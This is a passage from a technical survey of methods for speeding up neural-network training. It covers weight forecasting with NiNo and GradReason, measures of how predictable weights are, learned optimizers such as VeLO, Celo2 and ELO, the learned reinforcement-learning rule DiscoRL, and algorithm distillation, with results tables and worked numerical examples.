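| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 14,000 | 27.0% | 29.3% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 26.8% | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| LM1B (news text) | 1.2 million | 32.6% | 26.1% | 50.0% |
| LM1B | 1.6 million | 31.9% | 23.4% | 48.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 56,000 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57,000 | 26.5% | 27.9% | 49.8% |
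| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63,000 | 20.7% | 25.0% | 44.3% |
| LM1B | 3.4 million | 29.8% | 27.7% | 48.9% |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 3.4 million | 33.3% | 25.9% | 48.1% |

NiNo's training data came from the first four tasks, but it did almost as well on the other five. Straight-line extrapolation, which uses no earlier runs, saved an average of 27.3% of the steps, slightly more than the 2023 nowcaster's 26.5%. When Knyazev and colleagues gave that nowcaster NiNo's scaling method and shrinking jumps, its average rose to 39.8%. NiNo averaged 48.9%, so its graph accounts for at most about nine percentage points of the saving.

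The savings were smaller on larger models. NiNo reduced the number of training steps by about 40% for a language model with 7 million weights, 15% for one with 29 million, and about 30% for the largest model, a Llama-style Transformer with 111 million. Much of the largest model's extra size comes from its larger vocabulary, since it has the same number of layers and the same width as the 29-million-weight model. Forecasting added 1.5% or less to the training time.

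*Less is More* (2025) describes a one-layer network that predicts weights many steps ahead, to avoid most of the remaining training. The method in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) predicts a model's future accuracy instead of its weights.

### What a better learning rate leaves to save

The baseline in these tests kept its learning rate constant. For the Llama-style model, Knyazev and colleagues also tried five different rates. The results below are perplexities, which measure how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

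| Learning rate | AdamW, 14,000 steps | AdamW with NiNo, 14,000 steps | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 28.12 | 24.01 | 36% |
| 0.0002 | 24.44 | 22.37 | 29% |
| 0.0004 | 23.59 | 22.52 | 21% |
| 0.0006 | 23.30 | 22.52 | 14% |
| 0.0008 | 23.74 | 22.98 | 14% |

NiNo was trained on language runs that used a learning rate of 0.0002, which was too low for this model. At 0.0006, the best rate for AdamW alone, NiNo's saving was only half as large. Raising the rate from 0.0002 to 0.0006 brought AdamW to a perplexity of 24.50 in 10,000 steps, almost the 24.44 that it had needed 14,000 steps to reach at the lower rate. Tuning the learning rate alone thus gave most of the speed-up that NiNo had provided at 0.0002. NiNo still helped after tuning, and its best perplexity (22.37) was clearly better than AdamW's (23.30).

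Knyazev and colleagues ran one test of NiNo with a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve during the run. A vision Transformer with 11 million weights, trained on shrunken ImageNet pictures, reached 50.4% accuracy with NiNo and 49.6% without. They had to multiply NiNo's predicted changes by 0.1 to keep training from diverging. They give a single figure for each version, so the 0.8-point gain could be partly due to chance.

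Simple extrapolation has also been tested on larger models. McEntire (2026), in *Leap+Verify*, used straight lines and parabolas to predict the weights of two language models, with 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, trained under a cosine schedule. A prediction passed only if it lowered the loss on held-out text. For the larger model, in phases of moderate stability, 37% of straight-line predictions five steps ahead passed. But at 64% of the larger model's checkpoints, compared with 4% of the smaller model's, internal activations were changing too fast for any prediction to be attempted. The runs lasted only 2,000 steps, so this difference may reflect early training more than model size. The 37% is also a pass rate on saved checkpoints, not a saving in training time, and a prediction could pass without matching what five real steps would have achieved.

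In McEntire's most dramatic result, extrapolating from Adam's running averages raised the loss by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Errors in the printed formula are a simpler explanation than the instability of momentum. The formula leaves out the learning rate of 0.00005, which makes each predicted step 20,000 times too long, and it has the wrong sign.

### Which weights are predictable

A weight's past can help predict its future if the gradients from successive batches share a direction, because the steps then add up to a steady drift. When the gradients mostly cancel, the weight wanders and extrapolation fails. The August 2026 study *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* measures this in two main ways.

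The first measure, element-wise sign agreement, is the share of weights whose latest update has the same sign as their movement over the next five steps. Random movement would give 0.5. Here a "step" is the interval between two saved copies, which is one epoch for the image models and 1,000 training steps for Pythia.

The second, the future residual ratio, asks how much of the coming movement is in a direction that recent updates do not cover. Let d be the vector of the coming movements of all the weights in a group, and let P project it onto the space spanned by the last five updates. Then

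future residual ratio = ‖d − Pd‖ / ‖d‖

A ratio of 0 means that some combination of recent updates reproduces the coming movement exactly, and a ratio of 1 means that no combination reproduces any of it. For example, suppose three weights have a single past update of (2, −1, 2) and then move by (2, 1, 2). Two of the three signs agree, so the sign agreement is 0.67, and the residual ratio is about 0.63. The two measures can disagree. If a weight reverses direction at every step, its signs never agree, but its movement is easy to predict.

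The researchers compared two classes of weights. The first consists mainly of biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its activations, and normalisation weights, which rescale them. The second contains the large matrices that do most of the computing. Biases and normalisation weights had higher sign agreement in 29 of 32 training runs, and did better in all 32 on a third measure, based on explicit forecasts of the direction of movement. In Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion weights, they did better on all three measures at every checkpoint examined.

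These weights are also a tiny part of a model, so forecasting them would save little computation. In the 70-million-weight Pythia they make up 0.06% of the total. In that model's large matrices, sign agreement fell below 0.5 early in training and reached a low of 0.43, which means that the weights reversed direction more often than they kept going. Some groups of weights inside the matrices were much more predictable, but they accounted for only about 6% of the measurements, and the predictable groups changed during training. In the feed-forward layers, a group typically stayed predictable for a single checkpoint. In the attention matrices that produce queries, keys and values, it typically stayed predictable for five checkpoints in the 70-million-weight model and two in the 160-million-weight model. A forecaster for a large model would therefore have to keep checking which groups it can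 predict.

Predictable movement is also not always useful. Weight decay, a common setting, adds a steady drift by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. In one image model, the strongest weight decay tested raised sign agreement to nearly 0.90, but accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 75.5% with half as much decay.

The researchers also ran a small test during training, replacing weights in two small vision Transformers with forecasts that passed a consistency check. When every weight was eligible, the method replaced about 24% of them and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.62 points on one model and 0.73 on the other. When only biases, normalisation weights and similar vectors were eligible, it replaced under 1% of the weights and raised accuracy by 0.94 and 0.87 points. It is uncertain which version is better, because each had only three runs and the first model's gain with every weight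 eligible varied by 0.43 points between runs. However, most of the forecasts in the large matrices seem to have been unnecessary for the gains.

The checkpoint spacing limits how far these findings apply to NiNo. Changes in the weights over 5,000 Pythia steps may be unpredictable even if changes over the next few hundred steps are predictable.

### Forecasting backwards from forgetting

Forecasters can also use a sequence of weights that ordinary training would not produce. In *Learning from Oblivion*, Jang, Kim and Kim (2025) first train a model on a full dataset, then keep training it on smaller and smaller parts of that dataset. At each stage the model forgets some of what it could learn only from the larger set. In reverse order, the saved weights show how a model changes as it gets more data. The method extrapolates this reversed sequence one stage beyond the full dataset to predict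 the weights the model might have had with twice as much data.

The forecaster has 9,425 weights and, like the early nowcasters, treats each of the model's weights separately. Its inputs are five saved values of that weight and the differences between them. Jang and colleagues trained it on forgetting sequences from small networks. To forecast further ahead, they feed a forecast back in as the newest value and predict again, which simulates four or eight times the data.

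In one experiment they pretrained the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, applied the forecast, and then trained the network on CIFAR-10. Final accuracy was 92.40% without a forecast, 93.00% with the forecast for twice the data, 93.27% for four times and 93.55% for eight times. Straight-line forecasts gave 92.70% for twice the data but 92.13% for eight times. As with the 2017 network, learning from earlier histories made the most difference in the longest forecasts.

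Any gain must come from making better use of the existing data. The forecast for twice the data, made from half of CIFAR-100, led to 92.58%, which is better than the 92.40% from actually pretraining on the whole set. The forecast for eight times the data, made from an eighth of the set, led to 92.22%, which is below that 92.40%. These results do not show that the forecast reproduces the effect of more data, so it is probably safer to treat it as a good starting point for further training than as a simulation of a bigger dataset. A drawback is that every new model needs its own series of forgetting runs.

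### A language model picks the update

In all these methods, people fix the forecaster or its formula before the run starts. *GradReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) uses a language model to write new forecasters during the run. Every ten epochs, the model receives the last ten weight snapshots, the average gradients of recent epochs and the validation results. It writes a short Python program that computes new weights from this record, and specifies which of the next ten epochs the program should replace.

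The program cannot use training images or compute new gradients. The system accepts the program's weights only if accuracy on 5,000 held-out images falls by no more than 0.3 points and the loss rises by no more than 1%. Otherwise, it restores the earlier weights and runs a normal epoch.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three kinds of image network. With Claude Opus 5.5 writing the programs, the runs needed an average of 53.8 epochs of real training, 32.8% fewer than the standard recipe's 80. Accuracy was 0.31 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 lower to 0.09 higher. On ResNet-18, accuracy was 0.94 points lower, even though every replaced epoch had passed the check.

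In every run, Opus chose to average recent snapshots, and it mostly did not forecast. In one case, after ten epochs, the current weights scored 84.28% on the held-out images. Extrapolating one epoch ahead gave 48.22%, while averaging the last five snapshots gave 88.66%.

The one-weight example from the beginning, where the best value is 2, shows how this can happen. Suppose noise late in the run makes the weight bounce between 2.6, 1.5, 2.2 and 1.7. The average of these values is 2. Repeating the last step, from 2.2 to 1.7, gives 1.2, which is further from 2 than any of the four. Extrapolation amplifies noise because it gives one of the past values a negative coefficient, whereas averaging reduces noise by using equal positive ones. Averaging should usually work better than extrapolation when a high learning rate makes the weights bounce like this, reversing direction more often than they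 continue.

Tests with two fixed rules confirmed that the choice of update mattered more than the presence of a language model. A rule that could only extrapolate the last change in the weights saved 5.4% of the epochs, and the system rejected 70 of its 92 attempts. Adding averaging to the rule raised the saving to 25.0%. Averaging was already well known, and an earlier pilot had included hints about it in the prompt. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues removed those hints for the main runs, and Opus still used averaging. Claude Sonnet 5 used it in only one of twelve runs. Most of Sonnet's accepted updates hardly changed the weights, so it was in effect skipping epochs while the learning rate kept falling.

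### Against a shorter run

A user who wants to save a third of the epochs can plan a shorter run, with a learning rate that falls to zero by its end. Compared with this baseline at the same number of real epochs, Opus was ahead by 0.18 points (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.54). The averaging rule was ahead by 0.29 points, and its interval also included zero. So the savings largely disappear compared with a well-planned short run.

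Averaging weights helps less as the learning rate falls, because averaging and a lower rate both reduce the bouncing that noisy steps cause. In the GradReason runs that Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues traced in detail, averages raised accuracy by several points early on, when the learning rate was high, but the gain vanished after the next ordinary epoch. The gains shrank as the rate fell. They report the same tendency in earlier work on averaging the latest checkpoints, which reached intermediate accuracies dozens of epochs sooner but lost much of its lead towards the end of training. They also cite a 2023 study by Jean Kaddour and colleagues, in which several methods for training language models faster lost their advantage over ordinary training with a learning-rate schedule fitted to the same compute budget.

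This casts doubt on the larger savings reported for learned forecasters. Knyazev and colleagues did not compare NiNo with checkpoint averaging, and GradReason's fixed rules used simple extrapolation, not a learned forecaster. A direct comparison would run NiNo, averaging and a shorter schedule on the same budget. Until then, the best estimate of what NiNo saves over a tuned but constant learning rate is the 14% from the Llama-style model. That is the largest model Knyazev and colleagues tested NiNo on, and the public run whose loss Li and Liu forecast is nearly 5,000 times larger.

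With a language model in the loop, training paused while the language model worked. An Opus run therefore took 39% longer than the full 80-epoch recipe, and it cost $0.68 in fees. The delay would matter less for models whose epochs take minutes instead of seconds.

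## Update rules learned from many training runs

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that replaces Adam entirely, whereas a weight forecaster such as NiNo is applied only once every 1,000 steps, with Adam handling the rest of the run. At every step, the learned optimizer takes the gradient and some running averages as input and outputs the change to each weight. An outer loop trains it on many runs and scores it by how well those runs go. The finished optimizer can then train any number of later models.

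### A small network in place of a formula

In Adam, people chose both the running averages and the formula that combines them. A learned optimizer usually keeps hand-picked averages and learns the formula. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe a version from 2022 that several later optimizers build on. For each weight of the model it computes 39 numbers. They include the gradient, three running averages of the gradient, and 11 signals of how far the run has got. The averages have decay factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, so they cover roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. A network with 197 weights of its own turns the 39 numbers into a direction d and a magnitude m, and then

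weight change = −0.001 × d × e^(0.001 × m)

The learned optimizer uses the same 197 weights to update every weight in the model, so an optimizer trained on a tiny model can also run on a huge one. The outer loop's search includes rules very close to Adam, such as one where d is the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient.

Call the optimizer's own weights φ. The outer loop looks for

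the φ that minimises the average over tasks of (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T) / T

where L₁ to L_T are the losses at each step of a run that used φ. Some optimizers count only the final loss. Either way, the outer loop learns from the loss histories of many runs, while the network that it trains works from gradients.

### Why the outer loop avoids its own gradient

The obvious way to improve φ is gradient descent again. The program would work out how the loss at the end of a run depends on φ, back through every step. On long runs this tends to fail, and the one-weight example shows why. The loss is (w − 2)²/2 and the weight starts at 10. Let the step size s be the only thing that the outer loop can change. After T steps the weight is

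2 + 8 × (1 − s)^T

and its slope with respect to s is −8T × (1 − s)^(T − 1). After 100 steps with s = 0.5, the slope is around 10⁻²⁷, which is useless as a signal. With s = 2.1 the run diverges and the slope is about 10 million. A real network has many directions with different curvatures, so both problems can occur in the same run.

Evolution strategies get a slope without going back through the run. They add a small random nudge ε to φ and train a model, then subtract the same nudge and train another. If J is the score of a run, the estimate is

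slope ≈ [J(φ + ε) − J(φ − ε)] × ε / (2σ²)

averaged over many nudges, where σ is their typical size. In the example, let J be the loss after two steps. A step size of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.82 and a step size of 0.4 gives 4.15. With ε and σ both 0.1, the estimated slope at 0.5 is −16.6, and the exact value is −16. The method needs no record of the steps in between. It also estimates the slope of a smoothed score, averaged over nearby values of φ, so a single freak run has less influence.

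However, each estimate requires at least two complete runs. Cutting the runs into segments and updating φ after each one takes much less computation per update, but the simple version is biased. A change to φ in the first segment also affects the losses in later segments, and an estimate based on one segment at a time omits that effect. Persistent evolution strategies, which Paul Vicol and colleagues introduced in 2021, correct the bias by adding up the nudges across segments. Suppose the nudge is 0.10 in the first segment and −0.04 in the second. The method multiplies the second segment's loss by the sum, 0.06, because the first nudge still affects the model's weights. A 2,000-step run in segments of 50 steps then yields 40 updates to φ instead of one.

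### From 4,000 TPU-months to 4.5 GPU-hours

In *Learning to Learn by Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent* (2016), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a recurrent network to output weight updates. For years afterwards, such optimizers worked mainly on tasks like those they had been trained on. To overcome this limit, Luke Metz and colleagues trained VeLO, a "versatile learned optimizer" released in 2022, on thousands of varied tasks. The training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning), which Moudgil and colleagues estimate was about ten times the compute used to train the language model GPT-3. Users specify only the length of the run. At each step VeLO takes in the training loss as well as the gradients, and it sets its own step size. It beat Adam on a wide range of tasks but did not generalize to models with more than about 600 million weights.

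Moudgil and colleagues then went in the opposite direction. Their Celo (2025) needed 24 GPU-hours of outer-loop training and Celo2 (February 2026) needed 4.5. At each step, Celo2 does the following:

1. It updates its running averages. Each weight has three averages of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and each matrix has averages of the squared gradients along its rows and columns. The published algorithm also passes the loss and the step number to this line, but the published code feeds neither of them to the network.
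2. For each matrix of weights, it puts together the input features: the gradients, the weights themselves and the averages. It divides each feature by its root mean square over the matrix, so the overall scale drops out.
3. A network with two layers of eight units turns the features of each weight into a single number, the proposed change.
4. It orthogonalises the matrix of proposed changes. Any such matrix is a sum of independent patterns with different strengths, and this line makes the strengths roughly equal.
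5. It divides the result by its root mean square, so the typical change has size 1.
6. It multiplies the result by the learning rate, subtracts it from the weights and applies weight decay.

The fourth line comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. It divides the matrix by its overall size and then applies a fixed polynomial five times, each time changing every strength x to 3.4445x − 4.775x³ + 2.0315x⁵. Two strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.70 and 0.75, so the pattern that was nine times weaker now has slightly more influence.

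The fifth line removes the magnitude the network proposes, so the step size is entirely up to the user. In the language model tests, the best learning rate ranged from 0.000464 for a model with 30 million weights to 0.00002 for one with 1.3 billion, a factor of 23. The user also has to choose the schedule by which the rate rises and falls. Moudgil and colleagues deliberately left this part to the user. Celo had learned its own schedule, and they blame that for its failure on large tasks.

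### Four tasks with tiny pictures

Celo2's outer loop trained small networks to classify 8-by-8-pixel images from four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps. To get more variety from four tasks, the outer loop multiplied each model's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. On the 30-million-weight language model, a simpler version of the optimizer reached a validation loss of 3.81 with this rescaling and 4.42 without it.

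Moudgil and colleagues then used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times as many as the models in the outer loop had. Training stayed stable, and Celo2 ended ahead of AdamW and VeLO. On an image classifier that trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in the outer loop, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games it did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO stagnated at much lower scores.

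In these comparisons, Celo2 and AdamW each had the best of many settings, while VeLO ran once in its self-tuning mode, as its designers intended. The decay factor of 0.999 in AdamW's squared-gradient average may also have put AdamW at a disadvantage. Moudgil and colleagues call 0.95 the standard choice in recent language model work and use it in Celo2, where switching from 0.999 to 0.95 lowered the loss from 3.89 to 3.81. The values of φ came from the tiny pictures alone, but people chose the number of hidden units, the decay factor and other design features by their results on a language model.

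The comparison with Muon is more informative, because one version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in orthogonalising the output of its learned network instead of a running average of the gradient. On a language model with 124 million weights, this version had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run, but the final losses were 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon, a difference too small to mean much. By the end of training, the learned network had provided almost no improvement over Muon's hand-designed rule.

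### Longer runs in the outer loop

A better outer loop might widen the gap. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that starting every run from random weights wastes effort. The optimizer soon learns to handle the first few hundred steps, but most failures come later, when small errors in the updates have piled up. Their method, ELO, finds the point of lowest loss in each run's history and saves the run's state at that point. The next run resumes from a saved state with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh.

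Used alone, this made outer-loop training unstable because an untrained optimizer started on the hardest stretches. Huang and colleagues first train the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed expert, then gradually relax this requirement. They score the direction of each update separately from its size, and direction mattered more. Muon was the best expert for the Celo2 design, and Adam was the best for a simpler optimizer that handles each weight separately.

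The outer loop used the same four image datasets and took less than seven GPU-hours. The new version of Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. On ImageNet, a vision Transformer reached 76.4% accuracy with the new version, 75.9% with the original Celo2 and 74.0% with AdamW. ResNet-50, an older network, reached 76.1% with the new version and 75.8% with each of the other two. The learned optimizers overfitted unless the training images were distorted more heavily than is best for AdamW, so each method had its own distortion setting.

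At 1.3 billion weights, Muon had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues write that their optimizers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest that a larger set of outer-loop tasks would help, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

### Ten optimizers that trained one another

In all of this work, a hand-designed optimizer such as AdamW updates φ. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed the hand-designed optimizer in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*. They started ten learned optimizers with random weights and used members of the group to update one another's φ. This created three levels of learning, in which the ordinary models learned their tasks, the optimizers learned to train those models, and a selection process determined which optimizer should train which.

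About every three hours, the selection process picked two optimizers at random and tested both on 100 tasks. It kept the weights of the better one and the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it then replaced that trainer with another random member of the group. The process ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores, or 120 million core-hours.

At first the optimizers diverged or learned slowly, because the optimizers training them were no better. After several days the best ones matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. Outer-loop training then sped up, and they eventually beat Adam even when its learning rate was tuned separately for each task.

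This is self-referential learning in a fuller sense than when a network edits its weights for only one sequence, because the improved optimizers stay in use and train their successors. But Metz and colleagues tested the optimizers only on the kinds of tasks used to train them. They also report no run in which Adam trained the optimizers on the same budget, which would show whether the feedback loop saved time. Han and colleagues' equal-start test for a revised improver would suit this case well. Much of the early progress presumably came from selection, a procedure that people designed.

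### A network that sets the targets

In supervised learning, the loss function is usually easy to write down, and the hard part is lowering it. Reinforcement learning has no such obvious loss function. An agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and gets rewards instead of right answers, so the update rule must also specify what the agent should learn from its experience. Hand-designed rules do this with an equation. For example, the deep Q-network (DQN), a well-known method from 2015, trains the agent to predict future reward. The target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the agent's own estimate of future reward from the next situation.

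In DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, a neural network called the meta-network produces the targets. Each agent outputs the probabilities of its possible actions, as usual, and also a set of predictions that start out with no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes in:

- the actions that the agent took
- the rewards that followed
- the agent's action probabilities and predictions

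DiscoRL's learned rule outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. Adam, an ordinary optimizer, then adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. Celo2 learns a different part of the update rule, which is how to change the weights to reduce a given loss.

Suppose an agent gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, goes right and scores. The meta-network might set a target of 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right. If the score came from an earlier move and going right was a mistake, a good meta-network would set a different target. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are arbitrary, and it has to learn from the results which targets to set.

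The outer loop trains hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment and all sharing one meta-network. It measures how well the agents perform after their updates and calculates how a small change in the meta-network would have improved that performance. Here the outer loop does take gradients through the inner loop, over limited stretches of training. The computer has to keep the intermediate results of every step in the stretch, so memory use grows with its length. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the calculation to get the same result with up to 95% less of this working memory and up to 25% less time. DiscoRL uses the technique. Gradients are useful here partly because estimates made by randomly changing the outer-loop weights get noisier as the number of weights grows.

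Agents trained by the finished rule make predictions that no one specified. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions signal large upcoming rewards, and others signal how uncertain the agent's future choices will be.

### Disco57 and Disco103

Oh and colleagues trained two versions of the rule. Disco57 learned from 57 Atari games, and Disco103 learned from those games plus ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. Luo (2026) reports in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* that Disco103 achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari and ProcGen, ahead of PPO, a standard hand-designed method. Disco103 had trained on both collections, so these scores show how good a rule the outer loop can find for familiar games but are weaker evidence of how well the rule works on new ones.

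Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and both rules on three further environments: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods. The same rule can be used in environments with very different images and sets of actions because the meta-network takes the agent's outputs and rewards as input, not the images. The rule also worked for agents with many more weights and much more training than those in the outer loop.

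A 2020 predecessor, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, described a learned rule that determined both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The rule was trained on simple tasks such as grid worlds but still worked on Atari games. The main gain since then has come with richer environments. Oh and colleagues report that performance rises with the number, variety and difficulty of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience. Disco103 was trained on a larger, more varied and harder set of environments than Disco57, so comparing the two does not show which of these differences matters most.

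### What a rule owes to its training games

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used DiscoRL's published method to test whether artificial games could replace human-designed ones. In each of the 16 training games, a random neural network determined how the game's state changed after an action, and two more determined the rewards. Outer-loop training covered 225 million steps, whereas Disco57 needed about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in all, to reach its best version.

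On four similar games that the outer loop had not used, the new rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On every game designed by people, it scored higher than the untrained meta-network but lower than DQN. The table gives average scores after 4 million steps, with five agents per method. Higher is better, including for Acrobot, where scores are negative.

| Game | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
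|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard suggests that the transfer is weak because the artificial games reward or punish the agent at every step and end after 128 steps. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing a jointed arm back and forth to build up momentum before it can reach the goal, and the artificial games may contain few problems of that kind. Agents trained with the new rule had hardly ever succeeded at Acrobot after 500,000 steps, but four of the five had learned to reach the goal after 4 million.

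Disco103 did worse than a method from 2015 on four of six games, and on Breakout it barely improved on the untrained rule. But Disco103 had learned in a very different set-up. Gaspard's agents were small, trained briefly, and received the contents of the game's memory instead of pictures. The results suggest that a learned rule can lose much of its advantage when the agent and the training budget change, even on games from its own training set. They do not contradict the high scores on full-sized Atari agents.

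Unlike most hand-designed rules, Disco103 has a recurrent memory that it carries from one update to the next throughout an agent's training. The memory therefore holds a compressed history of the run. To find out what it is for, Luo reset it to zero after every update. In Catch, a simple game in which the player catches a falling ball, Disco103 normally worked whether the rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than usual. Without the memory, it still worked with larger rewards but not with rewards below the usual size. Apparently the rule uses the history to determine what counts as a large reward.

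Memory from another run can help or harm a new agent. Luo transplanted such memory into new agents whose rewards were a thousand times smaller than usual. Agents given memory from a run with the same reward scale scored 0.90 out of 1, while those given memory from a run with rewards a million times larger scored 0.53. When Luo also restored the mismatched memory after every update, so that the rule could not revise it, the score fell to 0.02.

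Luo also shows how easily a comparison of update rules can go wrong. When the actions in Catch were suddenly reversed, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but the difference came from old data rather than a more adaptable rule. Disco103 led by 0.52 in average score after the switch when the two agents had different-sized stores of past experience to learn from. It trailed by 0.09 when the stores were the same size, and by 0.32 when DQN's store was also emptied at the switch.

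### Why people still use Adam and Muon

Huang and colleagues note that hand-designed optimizers were still the usual choice for large models in 2026. The compute needed for the outer loop used to be a good explanation. Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, about 123,000 core-hours, and VeLO took far more. That much compute can still be worthwhile if enough people use the result, but someone has to supply it first. An optimizer can now be learned in 4.5 GPU-hours, which is negligible next to any large training run, so compute no longer explains much of the preference for hand-designed ones.

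A learned optimizer that takes little compute to train may even save money on tuning. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), the outer loop took 0.87 GPU-hours, while the search for good AdamW settings on one image task took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours. The learned optimizer had trained on runs of only 160 steps, yet it was still ahead of Adam after 250,000 steps on a small BERT language model, though it only matched Adam on a small GPT model. Nobody can afford 17 full-sized runs of a frontier model, so teams tune on small models and extrapolate to the large one. To do that, they need a rule whose best settings change predictably with size. Weaker generalisation across model sizes is therefore a serious flaw, even in an optimizer that performs best at 124 million weights.

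The learned rules also take more memory. Celo2 stores about five numbers per model weight, including the weight itself, while Adam stores three, so a checkpoint for restarting training would be about two-thirds larger. Each step takes about 1.3 times as long as with Adam because of the orthogonalisation. A simpler version of Celo2 without orthogonalisation is as fast as Adam but performs worse.

Hand-designed optimizers have meanwhile improved, and learned optimizers have adopted many of their ideas. Celo2 takes its orthogonalisation from Muon and uses Adam for some of the model's weights, such as biases. ELO begins by imitating Muon. These borrowings make the learned optimizers better but leave less of the update rule for learning to improve. Using a larger network for the learned part did not help. The simpler version of Celo2 did slightly worse on the language model with 16 or 32 hidden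 units than with 8, probably because its four training tasks, which use tiny pictures, contain too little for a larger network to learn. VeLO was trained on thousands of tasks and still failed on large models, though it also had to learn the step size, which Celo2 leaves to the user. No one has yet trained Celo2's design on as many tasks as VeLO.

The biggest published tests of Celo2 and ELO used models with 1.3 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of the largest models. Until someone tests a learned rule at a much larger scale, a team with a large model to train has little reason to risk using one. Errors in a learned rule can build up over thousands of steps before they appear in the loss, and a late failure in a very large run could waste weeks of computing time.

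## A transformer trained on the learning histories of other agents

Algorithm distillation produces a learner whose weights stay fixed while it learns, unlike Celo2 and DiscoRL, which are rules for changing a model's weights. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate reinforcement learning agents throughout their training, from the first random moves to near-perfect play. The transformer then got better with practice on a task that none of those agents had faced, using only changes in its context, the record of recent events that it takes as input. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

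### From saved histories to a student

An agent's policy is its way of choosing actions, and an episode is one attempt at a task. The method has three stages:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the source algorithm, trains a separate agent on each of many related tasks. The program saves every observation, action and reward in order.
2. A transformer, the student, trains on stretches of these histories. At each step it predicts the agent's next action from what came before.
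3. The student starts a new task with an empty context. It picks an action, and the resulting observation and reward go into the context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

The loss in the second stage is

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

where n runs over the tasks and t over the steps. The source agent's action is aₜ, its observation is oₜ, and hₜ₋₁ is the history up to the previous step. An action to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds 0.11. The loss contains no term for high rewards, which the student only receives as input.

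Suppose part of a learning history covers episodes 300 to 303 of an agent that is getting better at reaching a goal. To predict the actions in episode 303, the student has to infer the agent's skill from the earlier episodes and account for what the agent has learned since. If the student only copied the behaviour in its context, its predictions would always lag slightly behind the agent. Laskin and colleagues therefore argue that accurate prediction requires a "policy improvement operator", a function that turns a record of behaviour into somewhat better behaviour. On a new task, the student's own actions enter the context, and it can then improve on them.

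This argument works only if the improvement is visible within the context. If an agent barely changes over four episodes, the transformer can copy its current behaviour with almost no increase in loss.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect student would do with a context x:

P(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) × P_source(a | x, M), summing over all possible tasks M

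The student in effect estimates which task it faces, then acts as the source algorithm would at that stage of learning. Suppose that, given the context, the goal is 80% likely to be on the right and 20% likely to be on the left. If the source would go right with probability 0.9 when the goal is on the right and 0.1 when it is on the left, the student goes right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

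### An early and a late episode in Dark Room

In Dark Room, the agent starts each episode at the centre of a 9 by 9 grid and has 20 steps. It can move in four directions or stay where it is. It observes only its own coordinates. It gets a reward of 1 for every step on a hidden goal cell and 0 otherwise. The goal stays in the same place across episodes.

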